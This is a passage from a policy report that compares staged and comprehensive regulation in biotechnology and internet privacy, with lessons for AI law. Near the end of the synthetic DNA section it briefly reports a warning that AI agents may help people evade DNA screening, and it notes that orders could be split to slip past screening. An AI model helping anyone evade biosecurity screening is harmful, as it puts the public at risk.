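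The Senate bill also failed to give scientists the uniform rules they had asked for. Sullivan described deep concern that it would let states and cities impose harsher limits or ban the research. A Harvard biologist might have had to get a federal license and also satisfy the Cambridge council. Kennedy dropped the bill that September, and a simpler House bill stalled in 1978.

### Was the first measure enough?

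NIH could now relax its rules without asking Congress, but it was slow to do so. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, and while legislators were threatening to create a new agency, any loosening could look irresponsible. NIH eased the rules in 1978 and 1980, then loosened them much faster in the early 1980s. The episode probably set research back by no more than two or three years.

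The first measure is usually thought to have been enough, since NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) goes further and uses the history of the guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. "Self-regulation" is a generous description, because although scientists proposed the rules and largely wrote them, a government agency enforced them through its grants.

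The first reading fits the events better than a second one, in which the NIH guidelines displaced a statute. In support of the second reading, Congress might have acted in 1976, when alarm was at its height, if NIH had not had its guidelines ready. By 1977, opponents of the bills could point to a system that was already working. But the guidelines also helped to bring the bills about, because legislators wanted to extend them to industry, and the new evidence about *E. coli* would have hurt the bills with or without the guidelines.

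This makes recombinant DNA a poor guide to what happens when a danger turns out to be real, but it does show one advantage of starting with rules that officials can change themselves. A licensing statute written in 1977 would have rested on a risk estimate that was out of date within a few years, and Congress might have taken much longer to correct it than NIH did.

The lack of a statute mattered more in the 1980s, when companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the Agriculture Department took plants that might be pests, and EPA took pesticides and new microbes. The government believed it should judge the product and ignore the method that produced it.

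The old laws were a poor fit for some of the new products. The Agriculture Department could regulate the first engineered crops because most contained DNA from a bacterium that attacks plants. Developers later found methods that didn't need this DNA, and in 2011 the department told one company that its herbicide-resistant grass was outside the rules. The FDA treated a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug and took about 20 years to approve it.

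Forty years later the United States still has no general biotechnology safety law. This is the best evidence for lock-in among the cases here, since the arrangement has outlasted the techniques it was designed for. But engineered crops have not caused harm that would create strong demand for a replacement, so the arrangement may have lasted partly because it was good enough.

### Embryo research in Britain

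British scientists eventually campaigned for a licensing law. After the first birth through in vitro fertilization (IVF) in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the technique. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research. It also proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory.

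Before the government acted on the report, Enoch Powell, a member of Parliament, introduced a much harsher bill. Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* explains that the bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. IVF would have required a minister's permission. In February 1985 the bill passed its second reading, the first main vote in the House of Commons, by 238 to 66. It failed that year only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time.

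The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985 as an interim measure, according to the archive catalogue AIM25. The authority inspected clinics, reviewed research projects and published guidelines, including a limit on how many embryos a doctor should transfer at once. It had no legal power, so a clinic could operate without its license.

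The government set out its plans in a 1987 White Paper and introduced a bill two years later. The bill contained two alternative clauses on research, one banning experiments on embryos and the other allowing them under license. Parliament could choose only one, and continuing with voluntary licensing was not an option. In April 1990 the Commons voted for licensed research by 364 to 193.

The resulting Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allowed research for a few purposes, such as treating infertility and detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. A statutory regulator began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991.

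The voluntary body had given Parliament five years of evidence that licensing could work. Clinics had grown used to inspection, and supporters of research could answer the charge that it was uncontrolled. The new regulator also inherited tested guidelines and clinics that inspectors already knew. But the voluntary body was only one influence on the vote. Scientists and patients had organized a strong campaign, and a few days before the vote, doctors announced the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease.

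Britain's regulation of embryo research is the clearest success for staging in biotechnology, but the conditions were unusual. The Warnock inquiry had designed the full regime before the voluntary body began work, so campaigners for comprehensive proposals could also claim the case. The voluntary body presented itself as temporary, and in 1989 even renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority. Scientists also had a strong motive to support the law, because Powell's bill had shown that Parliament might otherwise ban their work. American biologists in 1977 had no comparable reason to want a statute.

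The act has lasted, but a comprehensive regime can also become outdated. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, said that scientific advances were testing the act's boundaries and urged the government to update it.

### Dangerous pathogens

American rules on dangerous pathogens began with a 1995 case in which a man with ties to a white supremacist group obtained plague bacteria by mail. He got them from a commercial supplier by claiming to run a laboratory. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could only charge him with fraud.

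Congress responded with a 1996 antiterrorism law that required the health department to regulate transfers of certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. From April 1997, any laboratory that sent or received one had to register with the CDC and document the transfer. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to report it.

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that kept anthrax, because the register covered only transfers. In October Congress barred several categories of people from possessing select agents. In June 2002 it required laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers, and required everyone with access to these agents to pass an FBI background check.

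The timing helps separate the effect of the register from that of the attacks. For more than four years, the register had not led to anything stronger. The Clinton administration asked Congress to control possession in 1999, but Congress did not agree. After the letters, it passed both laws within nine months. The laws almost certainly got enough votes because of the attacks, just as incidents were a major reason Congress considered stronger AI bills in 2026.

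The register still affected what Congress did with those votes. By 2001 the CDC had a list of agents, an office to run the program and contacts at many of the laboratories. Legislators could also see from the gap in the register what they needed to fix. Congress could probably have written a possession law without these, but laboratories and officials would have needed longer to put it into practice. This modestly supports staging, because the first measure made the second easier to carry out but did little to make it happen.

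Neither measure would necessarily have stopped the person the FBI eventually blamed for the letters, a researcher at an Army laboratory who already had permission to work with anthrax.

### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order had begun to use the select agent list for a different purpose, to check what customers were ordering. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how one company, Blue Heron, started comparing its orders with the genomes of select agents after the attacks of 2001. In 2002, scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA bought commercially.

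In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a more comprehensive system of regulation. Companies would screen every DNA order, DNA-making machines and their ingredients would need licenses, and a clearinghouse would look for related orders at different companies.

Congress passed a narrower, harsher measure that year, which set a prison term of 25 years to life for making the smallpox virus without authorization. It defined the virus to include any that shared more than 85% of its genetic sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime, and seven of them formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better-designed rules. A federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

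In December 2006, the same board also recommended that the government require common screening standards and make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. Epstein and colleagues give two reasons: officials could update guidance as science changed, and the government would not need to build a regulator.

The first reason proved mostly wrong. The health department issued its guidance in 2010 and did not revise it until 2023. An attempt to review it in 2018 lapsed, even though Canadian scientists had just shown that they could build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

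| Measure | Whom it binds | Shortest dangerous stretch that companies should detect | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2010 | Nobody | 200 base pairs | It does not |
| Revised guidance, 2023 | Nobody | 50 nucleotides | It does not |
| Framework, 2024 | Federally funded researchers | 200 nucleotides at first, 50 from October 2026 | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| National policy, 2026 | Federally funded researchers | 50 nucleotides | A federal agency tests screening tools and suppliers |

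States tried to act sooner. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after an industry group objected to a patchwork of state laws. In 2022, California passed a milder law on what its public universities should buy.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the first federal requirement by telling agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The framework written under it was due to take effect on April 26, and nine days later Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Like the AI reporting duty, the screening requirement was not written into statute, but this time Trump asked for a replacement with stronger enforcement.

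The new policy appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security group that campaigns for screening, describes how it will work:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a list of dangerous sequences and tests the software that looks for them.
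2. A supplier earns certification by putting every order of 50 or more nucleotides through an approved screening tool, verifying its customers and keeping records for at least eight years.
3. The screening tool's operator reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
4. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
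5. Federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers. A violation can cost them their funding at once and bar them from more for up to five years, and it can count against their whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stronger than the 2024 framework, but it leaves out privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves both groups may screen everyone for convenience, but one that serves only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

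*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, reports other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that a buyer could split an order into pieces too short to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, so the policy repeats the exemption for existing products that weakened chemical regulation. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money.

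### Would a law have come sooner without the guidance?

In 2026 Congress had both modest and strict bills on DNA screening. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* would support voluntary standards, and the committee advertises it as biosecurity "without regulation". In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for every company that sells to American customers, including audits and tests that try to trick the screening systems, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Companies could face penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Even so, Cotton called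 the bill a first step in his office's statement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

A House bill on the same subject followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) still lists it there. NTI wants sponsors to combine the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

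Industry support for these bills is the best evidence that voluntary screening helped. A company that screens pays for software and expert staff, while a competitor that skips screening can charge less. The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If screening adds $5 to the cost of an order, that is 5% of a $100 order but 20% once the price falls to $25. Companies that already screen therefore have good reason to want a law that makes their competitors screen too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill.

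In June, leaders of DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives' support is weaker evidence of a ratchet than the DNA leaders'. AI companies had not spent years screening orders, and a check on DNA suppliers may reduce the pressure for limits on AI models.

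Concern about pandemics and AI also pushed the federal government to act on screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the four years after 2022. Their count includes letters and reports, so it measures attention better than strictness. The rise came more than a decade after the voluntary guidance, which suggests that something newer caused most of it.

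Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, but the European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 without issuing guidance first. Mehta and Hopkins report that the law would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. They say adoption is likely in 2027, which would be within two years of the proposal.

The American sequence led to stronger rules, but very slowly. Officials took almost 18 years to adopt the funding condition that their advisers had recommended in 2006, and almost 20 to give it serious enforcement. Technology kept changing in that time. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA screening, was pleased with the November policy. But *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), a post published the next day, warned that researchers can now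 assemble genomes from short fragments and that AI agents may help people evade many current screening methods. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian still expect better screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if it became too easy to evade.

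## What does internet regulation show?

California passed two internet laws within a year of each other, with very different results. One required companies to tell people when their personal data leaked. It took effect in July 2003. Every other state had a similar law by 2018, and about half the states eventually required basic security too. The other law banned most unsolicited commercial email, but a weaker federal law overrode it before it took effect. On privacy in general, Congress relied on website notices in the 1990s and never passed a comprehensive law, while the European Union and California both strengthened their early laws.

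### How privacy notices became the standard

In 1995 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that companies tell customers how they would use personal information and get their consent, "tacit or otherwise", according to its *Privacy Report Introduction*. Tacit consent could mean simply continuing to use the service. Two years later, in a framework for electronic commerce, the White House urged governments to encourage self-regulation and warned that rules for such a fast-changing business would probably be out of date by the time they passed. The American Enterprise Institute now makes a similar argument about AI.

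In March 1998, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, looked at over 1,400 websites to check whether self-regulation was working. The FTC reported that 92% of the 674 commercial sites in its main sample collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency judged the sites by four principles: notice, choice about how a company uses the data, access to one's own records, and security.

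By early 2000, 88% of a random sample of sites had posted some kind of privacy statement, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Comparing this sample with the first overstates the improvement, because the agency drew the second from the busiest sites, which had been better from the start. Among the most popular sites, the share rose from 71% to 100%. But only 20% of the random sample at least partly followed all four principles, and only 8% displayed a seal from a private program that checked compliance.

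The FTC could punish a company for breaking its own privacy promises but generally could not require it to make any, so lawyers had a reason to keep privacy policies vague. California began requiring privacy policies in 2004, which led more companies to publish them but did little to limit what the policies could permit. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that Americans who read the policy of every new site they visited would need about 200 hours a year.

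### A law for children only

Congress made an exception for children. The 1998 survey included 212 children's sites, of which 89% collected personal information and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The FTC asked for a law that June, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months later. The law generally requires sites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13.

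COPPA let the FTC write the detailed rules, and in 2013 the agency extended them to newer techniques such as tracking a child across websites. But the age limit is in the statute, so only Congress can change it. The FTC had originally asked for some protection for older children too, including a right for parents to remove their data. Legislators were still working on children's privacy in 2026, 28 years after COPPA passed. In June, House negotiators agreed to include privacy and data broker provisions in a children's safety bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). In September, a House subcommittee set aside a social media ban for children and advanced a parental consent requirement instead (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

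A privacy law for everyone nearly followed COPPA. In May 2000 the FTC concluded that self-regulation was not enough and voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law with binding rules on all four principles and an agency empowered to fill in the details. According to the FTC's announcement, one dissenter, Orson Swindle, objected that this would give the agency "a blank check" to settle the difficult questions later. In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary supported some legislation but thought clear notice would be enough in most cases.

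Up to this point, events had gone much as supporters of staged asks would hope. The government had tried a light approach, measured the results for two years and recommended something stronger. Then a new president appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who said in October 2001 that it was "too soon" for a general law (FTC, 2001). He promised 50% more resources for privacy work under existing laws. He also pointed to a 1999 law whose requirements for banks had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices" (Chief Marketer, *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda*, 2001). Someone else could have seen the failure of those notices as a reason to restrict what banks did with the data.

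### Why the comprehensive bills failed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have restricted companies to the data they needed for certain permitted purposes and overridden most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians did not want to lose their state's law, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

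In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes its preemption as very broad, affecting stronger state laws such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans. House Republican leaders also disliked the bill, partly because it would have let people sue companies. The committee canceled its vote in June 2024, minutes before it was due to start.

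Business groups wanted a single national law that would preempt state laws and rule out private lawsuits. Many Democrats would accept preemption only in return for strict rules that people could enforce in court. State laws made this bargain harder each year. Each new one gave companies another reason to want preemption, but it also gave another state's representatives a law to defend, and California alone elects about one in eight members of the House.

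In April 2026 Representative John Joyce, a Republican, introduced the next attempt, the SECURE Data Act. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. But it would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and would not let individuals sue, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). A company accused of a violation would have at least 45 days to fix the problem, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill, SECURE Data Act*.

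The new bill set weaker limits on data collection than the 2022 bill. It would restrict companies to data "reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose, so a company could collect more by listing more purposes in its privacy policy. After three decades, the main federal proposal still relied heavily on notices. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called the bill's standard a step back at a hearing in June, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

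State laws contributed to this. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, argues that the bill generally follows the weak privacy laws that some states passed in recent years. State AI laws, by contrast, supplied wording for federal bills that were stronger than the state laws. The privacy bill's supporters replied that more than half the states had no general privacy law, so their residents would gain. In *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), the think tank ITIF also blamed the mixture of state laws for rising costs and confusion.

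Quinlan reported that by September the bill had almost no chance of passing that year. Democrats won Congress two months later. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) wrote that the result had closed the Republicans' path to preemption for at least two years and that the state laws would probably multiply.

### The weak federal law on spam

By 2003 unsolicited advertising made up about half of all email. That September California passed SB 186, which would have banned most such messages unless the recipient had agreed to receive them. Marketers who had resisted federal regulation now had a strong reason to want it before SB 186 was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect on the day SB 186 would have.

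| | California's SB 186 | Federal CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| First message to a stranger | Needs the recipient's consent | Allowed |
| Later messages | Need consent or an existing business relationship | Allowed until the recipient opts out |
| Who can sue | Recipients, email providers and the state | Federal agencies, states and internet providers |
| Damages | $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident | In most state lawsuits, up to $250 per message and $2 million in total |

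The federal act requires commercial emails to have an honest subject line, a real postal address and a way to opt out. Senders must honor opt-out requests within ten business days. The act overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except for rules against deception.

The opt-out rule lets every business send each person one message before that person has to opt out. If 1% of 20 million American businesses each wrote to you once a year, you would receive 200,000 messages, or about 550 a day, and all of them could be legal. You would also have to opt out of each company's list separately.

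Large retailers mostly obeyed the act. When the FTC tested 100 leading online merchants in 2005, about nine in ten honored every request to opt out. Ordinary spammers largely ignored the law. Alex Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009) analyzed about two million spam messages from 1998 to 2008 and compared the trends before and after the law. He found no effect on the amount of spam or on how much came from the United States. Compliance did not change for two of the three requirements he tested, and it fell for the third.

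His sample consisted of spam, so it could not show how many legitimate companies had improved their behavior. These results also don't prove that California's law would have worked better. European countries had to require consent for most marketing email from late 2003, but Europeans still received a great deal of spam from senders who hid their identity or operated abroad. SB 186 would probably have done more to restrain identifiable companies, including those that hired spammers, because any recipient could have sued them, but no state could try this approach.

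The act also included a possible next step by requiring the FTC to plan a national do-not-email list, like the do-not-call list that had just opened. In 2004 the agency advised against it because spammers could use the list to find working addresses. The FTC reviewed its rules under the act in 2019 and left them unchanged. By then, filters were keeping most spam out of inboxes, so there was less pressure for a better law.

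CAN-SPAM comes closer to pure lock-in than the other cases in this section. A stricter law already existed, and the federal one removed it.

### How breach notification spread

California's breach law, SB 1386, required companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person had obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a Social Security number. It did not require companies to protect that data. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, it was meant to get companies to reduce a problem by making them disclose it.

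The California law's greatest effect came from one disclosure. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought their records. Only California required such notice, and officials elsewhere quickly asked whether their own residents were affected. ChoicePoint then notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Over 20 states passed breach laws within the next year or so, and Alabama became the fiftieth in 2018. Without the California law, the public might not have learned of the incident that persuaded other states to act.

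Because states passed these laws at different times, researchers could compare trends in states with and without one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. A breach notice may prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have missed, so the complaint figures may understate the benefit.

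The evidence on security is also modest. In 2007 the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley interviewed corporate security officers, who said the laws had helped them get money and attention from senior managers. Security officers have an interest in saying so, but they were also well placed to know, since they were the people asking for the money. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked for signs of that spending by checking the age of the software on companies' web servers. He found that California's law led companies to use only slightly newer software.

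Many states later required companies to secure personal data. California passed a law in 2004 requiring companies to take reasonable precautions. Massachusetts issued much more detailed rules, which took effect in 2010 and included a requirement to encrypt personal data on laptops. New York added a security law in 2019. By about 2020, roughly half the states imposed some general security duty on private companies.

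Notification has a better record than most of the earlier reporting rules, though states did not always add security duties in response to experience. California added its security duty before the ChoicePoint scandal, and Alabama put notification and security into the same law. Half of the states stopped at notification or regulated only particular industries.

Starting in 2005, Congress repeatedly considered national breach notification laws but passed none that covered companies generally, so states could keep passing their own. At the June 2026 hearing, Representative Frank Pallone said the SECURE Data Act would override those state laws, Roll Call reported.

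The breach laws had another advantage over CAN-SPAM, because they applied to identifiable companies with reputations to protect. A spammer who already breaks the law has little to fear from a requirement to identify himself. Frontier AI developers are much more like ChoicePoint, so the breach laws are the better guide to what AI incident reports might do. But the breach laws required companies to write to the people affected, while California's AI law has companies report incidents to the state, so a report may attract no public attention.

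### Europe's two comprehensive laws

Europe's Data Protection Directive of 1995 was already comprehensive. Rather than starting with notices, it required member states to set binding rules on personal data and appoint independent regulators, whose powers could include banning use of the data. Several countries had passed data protection laws in the 1970s, and the directive was partly meant to bring national rules closer together.

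The directive also restricted transfers of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection, which put pressure on the United States to pass its own privacy law. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement in 2000 that supported American self-regulation. American companies could promise to follow a set of principles, and the FTC would punish those that broke the promise.

Within Europe, the main weakness was enforcement. Each country chose its own penalties, and many were small. In 2018 Britain fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under its old law, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

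In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly in every member state. It offered companies one set of rules instead of more than two dozen, which the Commission claimed would save them €2.3 billion a year. In return, they would face much larger fines. Companies lobbied hard, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 then helped the supporters of strict rules. The Parliament approved its version by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014, legislators adopted the final text in April 2016, and the law took effect in May 2018.

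The GDPR set the maximum fine at 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion. The GDPR also required companies to report many breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, which made breach reporting, a duty that began in California, part of European law.

The directive made this easier by creating regulators, who worked together and knew where the rules were failing. Companies already had to comply with some version of most of the principles, and differences between countries gave them a reason to want a single law. But the directive was a strong first measure with weak penalties, so we can learn little from its path to the GDPR about what follows a reporting rule. The GDPR also did not apply until 23 years after the directive was adopted.

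The GDPR also had drawbacks. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that it caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data practices that the law was meant to stop. In November 2025 the Commission proposed easing parts of the GDPR, including by giving organizations more time to report data breaches and requiring them to report fewer.

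### California makes its law harder to weaken

California's legislature passed the state's general privacy law under threat of a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent more than $3 million on the initiative and gathered enough signatures to put it on the November 2018 ballot. Technology companies feared a law that legislators could hardly amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day he could withdraw it. Both chambers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that day with no votes against it.

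The act gave people the right to learn what a company knew about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Its enforcement was weaker than the initiative's, because people could sue only over certain data breaches and had to leave other violations to the state's attorney general. Industry groups sought further changes in 2019, before the law took effect.

Mactaggart went back to the voters with Proposition 24, which passed in November 2020 with 56% of the vote. It added new rights and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The legislature can amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with its purpose and further it, so legislators can strengthen the law themselves but would need the voters' approval to weaken it. Courts would have to decide unclear cases, and the limit could hinder a sensible correction that reduced anyone's protection.

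A stronger law followed the compromise within 29 months. The first law gave Mactaggart a text to build on, and the attempts to weaken it gave him a reason to campaign again. But he had the money to collect signatures a second time, and California lets voters pass statutes directly. A campaign without those advantages might have seen the 2018 law weakened.

The legislature went further in 2023 with a law that lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request. Some companies now apply California's rules nationwide because those rules are the strictest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Privacy Framework Would Shift Power Back to Companies* (2026).

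Other states have mostly copied a weaker Virginia law of 2021, but Quinlan lists five states, including Virginia itself, that recently added restrictions to their existing privacy laws. Some of the new restrictions concern children, facial recognition and precise location. A modest state law has therefore not prevented later improvements, at least while Congress left states free to make them.

Congress can override Proposition 24 even though California voters passed it. The state's privacy agency opposed the SECURE Data Act because it would remove protections from more than 100 million Americans, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). A federal ceiling on privacy protections would have overridden Proposition 24, just as CAN-SPAM overrode California's SB 186.

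Congress has found one of its early internet laws hard to revise. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts generally may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Legislators wanted to protect small online services and let them remove offensive material without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Courts soon read the protection broadly, and companies such as Facebook and YouTube built huge businesses that depended on it. Many Democrats came to think the law let platforms ignore harmful posts, while many Republicans thought it let them remove too much, so the two parties wanted opposite changes. Congress did not directly narrow the protection until 2018, and then only for cases involving sex trafficking and prostitution. Because Section 230 removed a burden from companies, it is a better precedent for a bill that would give AI developers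 immunity from lawsuits in return for publishing a safety plan than for a weak reporting law.

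## Do larger demands help or hurt smaller ones?

A comprehensive proposal can fail and still help a smaller law pass. California's SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 in this way, because the governor's veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report that SB 53 drew on. But campaigners can't count on this effect. Disruptive protest by one group slightly raised support for a milder group in some experiments but not in others. There is less evidence on far-reaching demands, and it is also mixed. Advocates of AI regulation still disagree about whether to ask for everything they think is necessary.

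### Asking for too much first

In the "door-in-the-face" technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. It reverses the foot-in-the-door technique, which begins with a small request.

*Do social psychology findings persist over time*, from the psychologists' association SPSP, describes the best-known experiment. In 1975, Robert Cialdini's team asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. The team first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention center every week for two years. Those students refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17% of students asked only about the trip. Researchers in Cologne later repeated the experiment with 410 people and found the effect again.

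Cialdini thought that people feel obliged to answer one concession with another. In a second experiment, about 56% agreed to the small request when the same person had made the large one, but only about 11% did when a different person had. Later research has only partly supported his explanation. The effect does not grow with the size of the concession, and people often see the exchange more as a request for help than as bargaining.

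The average effect is small. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the early studies and found a correlation of 0.15 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. The technique worked only for socially useful causes, and only if the second request came soon after the first.

The newest review, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), found that the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to a request and 0.08 with carrying it out. If half of all participants said yes, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% said yes with the technique and 43% without it. An earlier review found no statistically significant effect on whether people followed through, according to the University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral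 Compliance* (2012).

If SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass, it was probably for reasons other than the door-in-the-face effect, although the sequence was similar. Senator Wiener asked Governor Newsom for a strict law, Newsom refused, and Wiener returned with a milder bill that Newsom signed. But the laboratory effect depends on a short delay, and a year passed between Newsom's two decisions. The effect is also weakest when people have to follow through on what they agreed to, and a campaign needs votes and a signature more than expressions of support.

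### Radical tactics and radical demands

A radical flank is a group whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. The radical flank effect is the group's effect on support for the movement's moderates. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effects" in 1984. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, he found that white donors gave more to moderate Black civil rights organizations in the 1960s as more radical ones emerged. Such histories are hard to interpret because a group may turn to radical methods when it sees moderates already gaining support.

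*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about one invented group and then about a more moderate one. The experiments varied the first group's demands and tactics separately and kept the moderate group's description the same.

In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Average support for the second group, on a 100-point scale, came out like this:

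| First group's demand | First group was peaceful | First group was destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Destructive tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 4 points, or roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. In the other experiment, on animal rights, the effect was the same size relative to the standard deviation. The radical demand raised average support by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

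Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what a group does than from its mission statement, which the group writes to make itself look good. Legislators and lobbyists read demands more closely, so this result may not hold for them. The researchers also acknowledge that people are more likely to contrast two groups when shown them in quick succession.

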